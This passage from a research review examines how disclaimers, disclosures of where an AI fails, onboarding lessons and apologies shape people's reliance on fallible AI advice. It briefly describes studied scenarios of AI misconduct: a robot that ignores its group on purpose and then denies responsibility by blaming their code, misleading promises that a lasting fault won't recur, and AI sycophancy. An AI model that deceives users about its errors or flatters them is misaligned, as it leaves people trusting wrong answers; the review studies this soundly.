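appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed ÷ share of unhelpful advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people followed both kinds equally often. The ratio for the logic questions was 1.17 without the disclaimer and 1.62 with it (p = 0.04).

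In the bean task, people can follow advice partway. Someone who first guesses 300, is advised 500 and settles on 400 has moved halfway toward the advice. Bo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with three definitions of following advice.

| Task and definition of following | Helpful advice followed, without → with disclaimer | Unhelpful advice followed, without → with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
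| Logic: switched to the advised answer | 66% → 71% | 56% → 44% |
| Beans: moved at all toward the advice | 91% → 91% | 85% → 78% |
| Beans: moved more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 61% → 53% |
| Beans: moved almost all the way | 47% → 39% | 32% → 21% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer seems to have worked, because people followed less unhelpful advice without giving up helpful advice. On the bean task, people who saw the disclaimer were somewhat less willing to copy either kind of advice in full. The drop was significant for unhelpful advice (p = 0.02) but not for helpful advice (p = 0.2), and the ratio did not improve reliably under any definition.

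Bo and colleagues also tested two other interventions, which highlighted uncertain words or withheld the final answer. These reduced overreliance in some cases, but each also significantly reduced how often people followed helpful advice under one definition in the bean task. The disclaimer looks better than either, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues tested the ratio twelve times, across three interventions and four definitions, without correcting for multiple tests. Only one result was significant, and its p-value was 0.04, so chance could easily have produced it.

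The confidence results give a little more support. On the logic questions, people who followed the model's advice generally became more confident. With the disclaimer, their confidence rose less when the advice was unhelpful than when it was helpful (p = 0.04). No other group showed this pattern. Across all groups, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones. In the bean task, the disclaimer had no such effect.

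A classroom experiment had a similar and equally tentative result. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students access to a GPT-4 tutor in spring 2024. The tutor often gave poor explanations for one difficult question, and students who revised their answers with its help lost marks on average. Those who saw a disclaimer in the tutor's replies lost 0.05 of a mark and those who didn't lost 0.14, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Both groups changed about the same number of answers. Students with the disclaimer wrote longer messages to the tutor, perhaps because it prompted them to explain their problem more carefully.

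ChatGPT's own warning had no detectable effect on how often medical students changed their diagnoses in a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. The trial gave 186 fourth-year students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an argument for the other, supposedly from ChatGPT. Half the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it.

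Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly lower it further. The students moved toward the advice only half as much as the average in earlier studies of advice. That explanation is reasonable, but "fail" in the title is a little strong, because the margin of error is wide enough that the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of a student changing a diagnosis. The cases were also ambiguous by design, so a change of diagnosis wasn't clearly a mistake, and the trial can't show whether the warning affected overreliance.

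### Asking people to stay sceptical

If a short notice is too easy to ignore, a stronger instruction might work better. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), Peters and Scharlau of Paderborn University tested this in four experiments with 131 people. Participants classified either geometric shapes or pictures that might be real or AI-generated, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a supposed AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

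All participants read that the AI performed well in general but could make errors. One group also read that its errors can be obvious to humans and that human intuition is a useful guide to them. This group was advised to use the AI's classifications but to stay cautious and decide case by case. The experiments therefore compared a strong warning with a mild one rather than with no warning.

The strong warning made almost no difference. People who read it accepted 44% of the wrong advice and 85% of the right advice, while the others accepted 46% and 86%. Peters and Scharlau calculated that the results for wrong advice were about 12 times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one, and that the results for right advice were about 25 times as likely.

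The researchers also measured how well people could tell the two categories apart, using a standard score that is 0 for guessing and rises with skill. Advice raised this score by 0.85 in the group with the strong warning and by 0.89 in the other group. One of the four experiments showed a benefit from the warning, and the other three showed none or a slight disadvantage. When the advice was right, people who had read the strong warning gained a little less from it, which is a small sign of underreliance. The abstract says the warning worsened performance, but the discussion describes "no change" with a small tendency toward worse performance, which fits the figures better.

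Participants also rated their trust and distrust several times. According to the abstract, trust rose after the AI got worse, but according to the discussion, it fell, so these ratings are hard to use as evidence.

### What makes a general warning work?

Peters and Scharlau suggest that a warning may work better if it stays on the screen than if people read it only once. This could explain why their instruction had so little effect and the disclaimer on the logic questions had more. However, Vicente and Matute's participants read their warning only once, and it worked in the second experiment. Kıyak and colleagues displayed theirs prominently and found no effect. A permanent notice may also become less effective as people get used to it. Bo and colleagues raise this problem, but their participants saw only four pieces of advice, too few to test it.

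Whether people can recognise an error when they look for one may matter more. Anyone could check the tissue pictures by comparing the colours. The Paderborn tasks were harder, and people's scores without advice correspond to getting roughly two thirds of the classifications right. Someone who doubts an answer but can't tell whether it is wrong may accept it anyway.

Even so, people who can check the advice sometimes follow it when it's wrong. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people who had read the warning still followed nearly a third of the wrong labels, which they could have corrected at a glance. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow advice against their own judgement to avoid conflict, or to avoid blame if they contradict the system and turn out to be wrong. If so, a better-worded warning may not help much, since these people already suspect that the answer is wrong.

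A general warning also doesn't identify which answers are less reliable. If B is right 90% of the time overall and a user gives every answer a 99% chance of being right, the user's Brier score is 0.098. A warning that lowers their trust to 90% for every answer improves the score to 0.090, the best possible for someone who trusts all answers equally. If the warning lowers it too far, to 80%, the score worsens to 0.100. A user who knows about the problem with dates can reach 0.046, but someone who has only read "this assistant can make mistakes" has no reason to doubt dates more than recipes.

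The same limit applies to checking. A user who reads only the general warning and picks answers at random has to check about 730 of B's 1,000 answers to find as many errors as there are among the 100 date questions. This hardly matters for tissue pictures, where a check takes a second, but few people would check that many of an assistant's answers about history or medicine.

This limit assumes that a warned user has no other clue about which answers are wrong. If the warning makes people read every answer more carefully, they may notice flaws in some and trust those answers less. This probably happened on the logic questions, if the improvement was real. Careful reading is less likely to help with B's wrong dates, which have no visible flaws.

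### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin take a similarly low view of general warnings in their June 2026 review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They looked for evidence on the assistants that companies, hospitals and employers offer to customers, patients and staff, but found little research on these assistants in real use. Most of the 18 studies they compare therefore come from related settings, such as AI-assisted search and quizzes. O'Laughlin works for Analysis Group, a consultancy.

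Blanchard and colleagues separate three things that a warning might change: whether a user suspects that an answer is wrong (scepticism), checks it against another source (verification), or lets it affect a decision (reliance). A change in one doesn't guarantee a change in the next. A customer might doubt an airline chatbot's account of the refund rules, look for the official policy, fail to find it, and book the flight anyway.

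The review concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covers, while descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. Its conclusion about general warnings rests on only three of the 18 studies, including the experiments on logic questions and medical cases. Vicente and Matute's work isn't among the 18, and its second experiment is more favourable to warnings than most of the evidence in the review.

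In the remaining study, by Spearing and colleagues (2025), warning people about AI as a source made them more sceptical of AI in general, but did not reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI-generated misinformation on their reasoning. A company that measured only trust would have counted this warning as a success. Nearly all the studies in the review measured reliance, but only two of the 18 examined scepticism. When a warning doesn't change people's decisions, researchers usually can't tell whether they didn't believe it, didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

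Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the organisation that prints the warning usually advertises the product too. Users may read on one page that an assistant is reliable and on the next that it can make mistakes, and they have to decide which message to believe. The advertisement could cancel out the scepticism the warning was meant to create. This is plausible, but the studies they discuss did not test it, and participants typically saw a warning without an advertisement.

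### What people like to read

Companies also have to consider whether users will tolerate a warning. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which sells AI products that carry such warnings, and the other two work for the Ad Council Research Institute.

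Seventy per cent of respondents already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said that it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer to a question about checking, 75% said that they check its output at least sometimes. These answers are self-reported, and some of the checks people described would miss many errors. About 11% said that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which wouldn't catch a wrong date from B unless they already had some idea of the right one.

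Respondents then read sample notices and longer explanations, and marked the phrases they liked or found helpful and those they didn't. The warning "AI can make mistakes" got roughly 1.5 favourable marks for each unfavourable one, while the advice "Verify the results" got about four. In the longer explanations, respondents reacted worst to text about AI giving inconsistent results. They liked the statements that AI is constantly improving and that their feedback helps.

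Kelley and colleagues recommend avoiding vague, repeated warnings, giving clear advice on how to check, and describing how the models are improving. They add that new users may need more reminders that AI makes mistakes. These recommendations are a useful guide to what annoys people, but respondents never saw an AI's answer alongside the phrases or decided whether to accept one, so the survey can't show which wording brings users' trust closer to the AI's reliability.

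People's preferences may even conflict with what helps them. In the experiment with logic questions and beans, Bo and colleagues found that all three interventions made people rate the advice as less helpful, including the disclaimer that seemed to help them reject bad advice. The unpopular text about inconsistent results could also be useful, because it gives people a reason to ask the same question twice.

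The popular phrase "constantly improving" is a form of error framing, since it implies that the causes of today's errors won't last. Candrian and Scherer's participants trusted a system more after an error if they thought it could learn. If users take the phrase to mean that an error they have just seen will soon be fixed, they may stop checking for it. B's users would be wrong to stop checking until engineers had repaired the problem with dates. Google and other developers also have a commercial interest in saying their products are getting better, so the phrase's popularity is a poor reason to put it in a warning.

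Some respondents asked for more specific information than any of the sample texts contained. They wanted to know how to check an answer quickly and how often AI is wrong, and one asked, "What categories are more reliable?"

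## Does telling users where an AI fails help them?

A *limitation disclosure* states particular conditions under which a system is unreliable, such as "This assistant often gets dates wrong." The respondent who asked Kelley and colleagues which categories are more reliable wanted one. For B's users, such a disclosure could in principle cut the share of wrong answers they accept from about 90% to 27%. For that to happen, someone has to find and describe the pattern, and users have to apply the description to the right questions without becoming careless about the others.

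The experiments below mostly compare a disclosure of where an AI fails with no disclosure, or with a figure for overall accuracy. None compares it with a statement that the errors are isolated.

### Turning errors into lessons

Stringham and colleagues describe the usual method for teaching people a model's failure patterns. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers and mark which ones it got wrong. A program looks for groups of questions with many errors, and a language model describes what the questions in each group have in common. Each description becomes advice, so "linear equations in one variable" turns into "do not use the LLM for linear equations in one variable". Finally, users study the advice, practise on examples and take a test.

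*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presented the first complete version. Its program represents each question or image as a point in a space where similar items lie close together. It then searches for regions where people make the wrong choice about whether to use the AI, which can differ from the regions where the AI often makes errors. Suppose a model gets 60% of anatomy questions right and people working alone get 40%. The model's error ratio (wrong answers divided by right ones) is 0.67, which is above Stringham and colleagues' threshold for a failure pattern. But a person with no other source of answers should still use the model.

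To describe a region, the program shows a language model 15 examples from inside it and five from outside. It then finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst, and has the model revise the description to account for both. One region contained empty highways at night. The first description didn't say the highways were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two revisions, the description included "a clear and uncongested highway".

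Users got one lesson for each description. They tried an example from the region and found out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description and the advice, saw how accurate people and the AI were in that region, and could browse more examples. At the end, they repeated the lessons they got wrong. In an earlier study, members of the same team asked people to describe the regions themselves, and only half described them accurately.

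### Traffic lights and exam questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks, with 50 people in each group. In the first task, people decided whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition system. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, which gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers.

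| Who answered | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, with advice on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, with both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). People also used the AI's answer 26% of the time instead of 17%. The AI and people alone were about equally accurate, so using the AI more often at random would not have raised accuracy. People probably got better at choosing when to use it.

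It is less clear that the descriptions were responsible. Another group read no descriptions but practised, with feedback, on examples from regions that a different program had found. They scored 80.4%, and chance could explain the two-point gap between them and the group given the full lessons. Every group, including the one without lessons, had read a card listing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of image, so the comparison shows what lessons add to a simple disclosure. Part of the card was useless, because it gave the AI's accuracy on images with one to four traffic lights (62%), and anyone who could count the lights wouldn't need the AI.

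On the exam questions, the lessons made no detectable difference. The margin of error, about five points, narrowly rules out a gain as large as the one for traffic lights, but not a gain of three or four points. People who saw the advice beside each question, without lessons, did about five points worse than people who saw no advice, although this could be chance (p = 0.10).

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the model's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people could already tell when to doubt it. They also point to the 20-point gap between the model and people working alone. The second explanation seems especially strong, because if people are that much worse than the model on average, advice to ignore it helps only in subjects where the model does unusually badly.

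### Were the lessons bad, or was the test?

To explain why the lessons failed on the exam, Stringham and colleagues examined the descriptions and the measure of success, because they had already shown that GPT-3.5-turbo has failure patterns on MMLU.

Stringham and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini rate how well each automatic method's descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A score of 3 means that the description misses important details. A simple method, showing GPT-4o the failed questions, scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the model and subject. Mozannar and colleagues' method never scored above 3.25, even though Stringham and colleagues had told the program how many patterns to look for, which nobody would know in practice. For abstract algebra, the simple method's description mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, while Mozannar and colleagues'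 method produced "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which fits almost any hard mathematics question. The scores measure only whether a method found the known patterns, so a method could score well and still produce false ones.

To examine how success was measured, Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people the same descriptions that Mozannar and colleagues had used. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. In an earlier pilot with six crowdworkers, the researchers had been confident in only two people's understanding of the task. Before and after the lessons, participants said for each of 20 exam questions whether they would use the AI, wouldn't use it, or were uncertain. The researchers scored them on how well they anticipated the model's failures.

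Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009), and the average gain was large compared with the differences between people (a standardised effect of 0.88). The lessons therefore changed people's predictions, even though the descriptions were imprecise.

However, the study had no control group, and participants saw the same questions twice. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the lessons, and participants scored a point for recognising this. None of the responses to these questions were correct before the lessons, when participants couldn't have known what the lessons would cover, but 63% were correct afterwards. This change alone would raise the average score by about 16 points (63% × 5 ÷ 20). The average gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the others, so most of it may have come from these five questions.

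Results also varied widely by subject. Participants' predictions improved from 60% to 92% correct for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. One lesson was that the model does well on questions related to sociology, and Stringham and colleagues suspect that participants applied it to the moral questions too. Participants predicted failure on the moral questions 16 times before the lessons, usually correctly, but only three times afterwards. For machine learning, they seem to have made the opposite mistake, applying a warning about quantitative calculations to questions that the model could answer.

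### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Stringham and colleagues didn't measure how accurately people answered the questions with the model's help, so the contrast between better predictions and unchanged accuracy comes from two studies with different participants. Still, predictions can improve without accuracy improving, because people who know that an answer is probably wrong may not know the right one.

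Suppose B's user learns to distrust its dates and answers all 100 date questions without it. If the user knows 25 of the dates, the number of right answers falls from 27 to 25, even though the user now predicts B's failures much better. If the user can look the dates up, the number rises to 100. Learning where an AI fails can therefore be slightly harmful or very useful, depending on what the user can do instead of accepting its answer. In the exam experiment, people who ignored the model had to rely on their own knowledge, which was usually worse. A study that let them consult a textbook might have found a benefit.

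Users' predictions of the AI's errors and the accuracy of their answers are therefore both worth reporting. The predictions show whether users have learned the pattern of errors, which accuracy alone can hide. But a company that reported only better predictions could claim success for a warning that left its users with more wrong answers.

### Matching the warning to the question

If people apply lessons about an AI's errors to the wrong questions, developers could tell them which questions those lessons apply to. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, using a simulated AI so they could decide where it would fail. They recruited 225 people, who each classified 30 items in one of three tasks (spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds). Each combination of task and condition had 25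 people.

The AI got 95% of 20 ordinary items right, but only 40% of one group of five and 20% of another. For the hotel reviews, these groups were reviews with fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Some participants saw a note on each of these ten items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

On the reviews and the birds, people who had the AI and the notes were more accurate than people without an AI. They were no better on the satellite images, which people labelled about 90% correctly by themselves. But the notes didn't reliably improve people's overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with having the AI without them.

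The notes helped most clearly with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who used the AI without notes did worse on these than people working alone, so the AI had misled them. The notes removed this disadvantage. Presumably people could tell the birds apart once they had a reason to look carefully.

On the fake reviews, the notes made no reliable difference to the items they appeared on. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know how to use the information. But there were only two possible answers, so if the AI was right 20% of the time, anyone who always chose the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. Few participants seem to have done this. Similarly, many of Li and Steyvers' participants never learned to reverse a backwards confidence score. A note that told people to consider the opposite answer might have worked better.

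### Does naming one weakness make everything else look safe?

Cabrera and colleagues say that the notes had a more consistent effect on the 20 items without one. People relied more on the AI for these items, perhaps because errors confined to a few well-defined groups made the rest of its answers seem dependable.

The evidence for this effect is weak. Compared with people who had the AI without notes, people with notes were about 7 percentage points more accurate on the unmarked reviews and about one point more accurate on the unmarked satellite images. These differences, and the one for birds, were not statistically reliable. If the effect is real, a trust questionnaire would not have detected it, since the notes didn't change people's ratings of the AI's trustworthiness or helpfulness.

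Extra reliance on the unmarked items was good in this experiment because the AI got 95% of them right, but it becomes a problem when many of the unmarked answers are wrong.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of unwarranted reassurance. The study's 272 participants judged whether people earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. One group also saw how accurate the AI was for similar individuals. When the AI was wrong, this group followed it less often than participants who saw only its answer if the accuracy figure was low, but more often if it was high. The high figures were correct for similar individuals but misleading in these cases, which the researchers had selected to make up half of the AI's wrong answers.

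Overall, people who saw these figures got 81.5% of their judgements right, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 78.0% for people without an AI. Showing the AI's confidence in each answer worked about as well (82.5%).

Research on social media labels has found a similar spillover, called the *implied truth effect*. When only some posts carry a warning, people find the others more credible, and according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), this happens even after researchers explain the labelling policy. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that labelling AI-generated images made people more susceptible to false claims that came with unlabelled images. Altay and Gilardi's earlier study of headlines found no such spillover. All these labels apply to individual posts, so the results only suggest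 how warning users that an assistant gets dates wrong might affect their trust in its recipes.

How much harm a warning could do depends on the share of errors it covers. Suppose users notice 30% of wrong answers through ordinary caution. A warning makes them check every answer in the named category and catch all the errors there, but they become less careful elsewhere. Date questions account for 73% of B's errors, so a warning about them would raise the share users catch from 30% to 73%, even if they missed every other error.

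GPT-4o's one weak standard in school mathematics accounted for only 11% of its errors. Even if a warning about that standard led users to notice every error on it, the benefit would disappear if the share of other errors they noticed fell from 30% to 21% (11% + 89% × 21% ≈ 30%). Implying that a model is safe elsewhere is therefore most dangerous when it has one real weakness but most of its errors are scattered.

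None of these experiments tested whether adding an error rate for the other answers prevents the spillover.

### Limitations that users can't match to a case

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) disclosed a different sort of limitation. Their 418 participants, a representative British sample, assessed an AI that screens photos of skin lesions for melanoma. In each of 15 cases, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the photo that had most influenced the result. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

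Each of five groups got a different introduction to the system. One saw no example predictions, one saw confident predictions, one saw unconfident predictions, and one saw an example of each. The fifth also saw an example of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion.

Trust was higher with the disclosure. Ratings averaged 73 in the fifth group and 67 in the group without examples, and estimates of accuracy differed by about the same amount. Ventura and colleagues conclude that only the limitation disclosure reliably affected calibration in individual cases. "Reliably" is too strong, because when they compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, these two groups' calibration differed on only three of the six for trust and four for estimated accuracy. Ventura and colleagues don't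 say in the article's text which group was better calibrated.

This comparison also mixes the effect of the limitation with the effect of the examples. The group that saw the same kinds of example without the limitation is a better comparison. Its trust averaged 71, a two-point difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.42).

If admitting a limitation does raise trust, people may be taking it as a sign of honesty. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that some participants read AI disclaimers this way, including one who became more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. But naming a fault can also lower trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 participants, some of whom saw a banner disclosing the AI's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They trusted the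 AI's performance slightly less than people who saw no banner (by 0.11 standard deviations), but the banners had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

Whether it raises or lowers trust, the disclosure about skin photos could do little to improve resolution. Users can't tell by looking at a photo whether a slight rotation would change the prediction, so they have no reason to trust one case less than another. A warning that the AI is unreliable on blurred photos would have been easier to apply, because users can see when a photo is blurred.

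Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than what they were told in the introduction. The set of cases a person saw, out of five, explained 31–33% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case ratings were, while the introduction explained about 3%. But some of this difference is built into the calculation. If everyone rated every prediction 70, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would count as perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 90% of the time would be off by 20 points, although nobody had learned anything. In the ratings themselves, the cases explained 6–7% of the variation and the introduction about 5%, so both effects were small and similar in size. Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they had little chance to improve with experience.

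### Showing people the errors

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) let people discover an AI's weaknesses by "debugging" it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, in two sets of ten, with an AI that was right on eight in each set. Between the sets, about three quarters of them did eight reviews as debugging exercises, in which they corrected the words the AI had highlighted as evidence, said whether its verdict was right, and got immediate feedback. The rest did the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks.

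The exercises didn't help. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements before the exercises and 28% afterwards, and their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses made people underestimate it. But changes in reliance didn't differ reliably between people who did the exercises and people who didn't, so tiredness could also explain the declines.

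Participants distrusted the AI too much even before the exercises. On average, they guessed that it had been right on about 5.8 of the ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. The exercises were unlikely to correct this, because the AI's verdict was wrong in half of them. The exercises also showed people examples of errors without describing the kinds of reviews where errors were likely, which made them more like a vivid general warning than a lesson about a failure pattern.

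### Keeping the list short and current

Cabrera and colleagues recommend describing only common or serious errors, briefly and in terms users can act on, because people start to ignore messages they see too often. But a short list may leave out many errors. Someone who memorised all five school mathematics standards on which GPT-3.5-turbo is weak would still have no warning about 62% of its errors.

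More general descriptions could help. In the bird task, the notes identified two pairs of similar species. One participant who saw no notes worked out that the AI usually recognised the main type of bird but "might get the sub class incorrect", a rule that covers both pairs. A rule like this is easier to remember than a list of species, and users could apply it to birds the AI hadn't been tested on.

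Users need descriptions of an AI's weaknesses until those weaknesses are repaired. Cabrera and colleagues point out that repairing one failure often causes others, and that the necessary training data can be expensive or hard to find. Because a successful repair makes the old description false, they suggest publishing new descriptions with each update.

Users who miss the update may keep following the old advice. Suppose engineers repair B and it now gets 97% of dates right. A user who still checks all 100 date answers will find three errors instead of 73 and soon realise that something has changed. But someone who rejects every date answer without checking has no way of discovering the improvement, and loses 97 right answers to avoid three wrong ones.

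## After an error, should it be explained as a slip or as a lasting fault?

After an AI makes an error, its developer or the assistant itself often explains what went wrong. The explanation can be meant to restore trust, so that people keep using the system, or to make trust more accurate, which may mean lowering it. Researchers who study *trust repair*, the recovery of trust after a failure, mostly measure whether trust is restored. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, define repair as any rise in trust above its level just after the failure, which counts persuading people to trust a bad system again as a success.

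Suppose a user gives each of B's answers a 90% chance of being right, then sees B get a treaty's year wrong and lowers the estimate to 70% for every answer. The user's Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.130. If B apologises for "a slip" and the user goes back to 90%, the score returns to 0.090. If the user instead learns that B gets most dates wrong but is very reliable otherwise, and sets the estimate at 27% for dates and 97% for other answers, the score improves to 0.046. Average trust is 90% in both cases, so a questionnaire about trust in B overall would show it fully restored both times.

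### When an explanation makes people too forgiving

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues found in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003) that restoring trust can conflict with calibrating it. Students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. They expected the aid to be good, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err (roughly, that shading and other natural features can look human) raised both trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

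The explanation described a lasting fault, since the aid would go on confusing shading with people. So hearing about such a fault doesn't always lower trust. Perhaps people worry less about errors they understand, which would fit Anthis and colleagues' suggestion that people mind unpredictable errors more than odd ones. The students could also have used the explanation to decide which photographs to examine more closely. But if that had been its main effect, they should have relied less on a poor aid.

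The experiment compared an explanation with no explanation, so it can't show whether saying "the aid slipped" would have raised trust more or less than the explanation tested. It is still more informative about calibration than most later work on apologies, because the researchers could compare people's trust with how good the aid was.

### Apologies, denials and promises

*Alexa, how can I trust you again?* (Harris, 2023) tested whether an AI's response to a failure changes how lasting the fault seems. In the first study, 109 people imagined working on a student project with a robot called Vero. Vero handed in its own app design instead of the one the group had agreed on, and the group got a B−. Some participants read that Vero didn't know how to program the agreed design, and others read that it had ignored the group on purpose. Vero then either apologised, or denied responsibility and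 blamed incompatibilities in the group's code.

Trust in Vero fell from 5.3 to 3.6 out of 7 after the failure and recovered only to 3.8 after Vero responded. Harris concludes that people saw the fault as more lasting when Vero denied responsibility than when it apologised. The average scores were 3.69 after a denial and 4.02 after an apology, on a scale from 1 to 5 (p = 0.02). These scores support the conclusion only if a high score means the fault was temporary, as the wording of the questions suggests. But the scores also had a strong negative correlation (−0.69) with the belief that Vero could improve, which makes sense only if a high score means the fault was lasting, or if Harris reversed the scores for that calculation.

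Even if Harris's reading is right, the apology may not have caused the effect. Vero also promised not to let the problem happen again and said nobody needed to worry about its competence the next semester. Participants may have believed this explicit claim that the cause would go away. The story ended there, so the study measured participants' trust and their beliefs about the cause, but not whether either was accurate.

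In Harris's second study, 21 people in eight teams did survival exercises with an "AI" that a researcher secretly controlled. Perceived stability didn't differ clearly between apologies and denials (p = 0.72). Harris calls the study inconclusive because it was small.

Promising not to repeat an error is risky when the fault is lasting. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on detecting and repairing robots' failures, reviews evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all lose their effect as failures accumulate. Breaking a promise lowers trust more sharply than failing again after a simpler response. The University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* describes a 240-participant study of four such responses, in which people also became less forgiving after several mistakes.

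A developer who calls a systematic error a slip is therefore taking a risk. If a user is promised that B won't get another date wrong and then asks for four more, the chance that all four are right is about 0.5% (0.27⁴), compared with 66% (0.9⁴) for A. However, people can only react to a broken promise if they notice it. B's wrong dates look just like its right ones, so the promise could keep trust high for as long as nobody checks.

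### Who gets the blame?

Most experiments on AI apologies vary who or what is blamed for the error, which is separate from whether the fault will last. In an *internal* apology the system blames itself, and in an *external* one it blames the user, the data or the circumstances. An internal apology such as "I looked up the wrong page" could describe a single lapse or something the system does every day.

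Chen and colleagues asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about how much fish oil to take. The doctor's first answer contradicted what participants already knew. The doctor then told half of them that it had retrieved inaccurate information and the other half that they had provided too little information. The doctor also offered either detailed advice or emotional support, and appeared either as a humanlike character or in an ordinary ChatGPT window.

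Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7 after the error, then rose to 3.88 after the explanation. It averaged 3.99 when the AI doctor blamed itself and 3.77 when it blamed the user, a difference that was statistically significant (p = 0.041) but explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The difference came from the ordinary ChatGPT window (3.96 against 3.49). With the humanlike doctor, trust was slightly higher when it blamed the user (4.06 against 4.01). Every participant got an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment how much trust would have recovered without one.

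Chen and colleagues measured only trust and people's intention to use such services again. Whether trust *should* have recovered depends on facts the scenario left out. If the doctor often retrieves inaccurate information, trust of 3.19 might already have been too high. If its advice was poor because users leave out their age or medication, blaming the user is a useful disclosure of a limitation, since users can supply those details next time.

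Other studies have conflicting results on whether an AI should blame itself or something else for an error. In Kim and Song's *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021), 193 people received investment advice from an AI that later made errors. According to a summary of that study in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a humanlike agent restored trust better by blaming itself, and a machinelike one by blaming its circumstances. In Chen and colleagues' *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (2022), 37 people rated agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. But in a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, described in *When Robots Say No* (2025), blaming external factors repaired trust best.

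*Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a study published in 2026, measured reliance as well as confidence. According to OwnYourAI's summary, participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser was accurate at first, then made a large error and gave no apology, a simple apology, or an apology that named an internal or external cause. The study measured reliance by how far participants moved their own estimates toward the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely.

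After an error and an apology, reliance on the AI fell by 0.45 and reliance on the human fell by 0.34. A simple apology from the AI didn't repair reliance or confidence. When people were estimating weights, which have a right answer, they returned to the AI's advice more if it blamed external causes than if it blamed itself. Giving a cause made no such difference when they were judging attractiveness. It didn't significantly restore confidence in either task.

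The internal explanation was that the tool did not yet support certain features in the image, and the external one was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images. Despite their labels, both describe a fault that would recur with images of the same kind, rather than a slip. The internal explanation also implied that the tool would improve, but it restored less reliance than the external one. This suggests that participants did not care mainly about whether the fault would last.

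Perhaps people took the internal version to mean that the tool was incompetent, and the external one to mean that it was sound but had been given poor material. More reliance is an improvement only if the advice is good. An apology that persuades people to follow the adviser on another unfamiliar image could lead to the same kind of error again. To test calibration, an experiment would have to show people both familiar and unfamiliar images after the apology and check whether they relied more on the advice about the familiar ones.

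### The explanations people prefer

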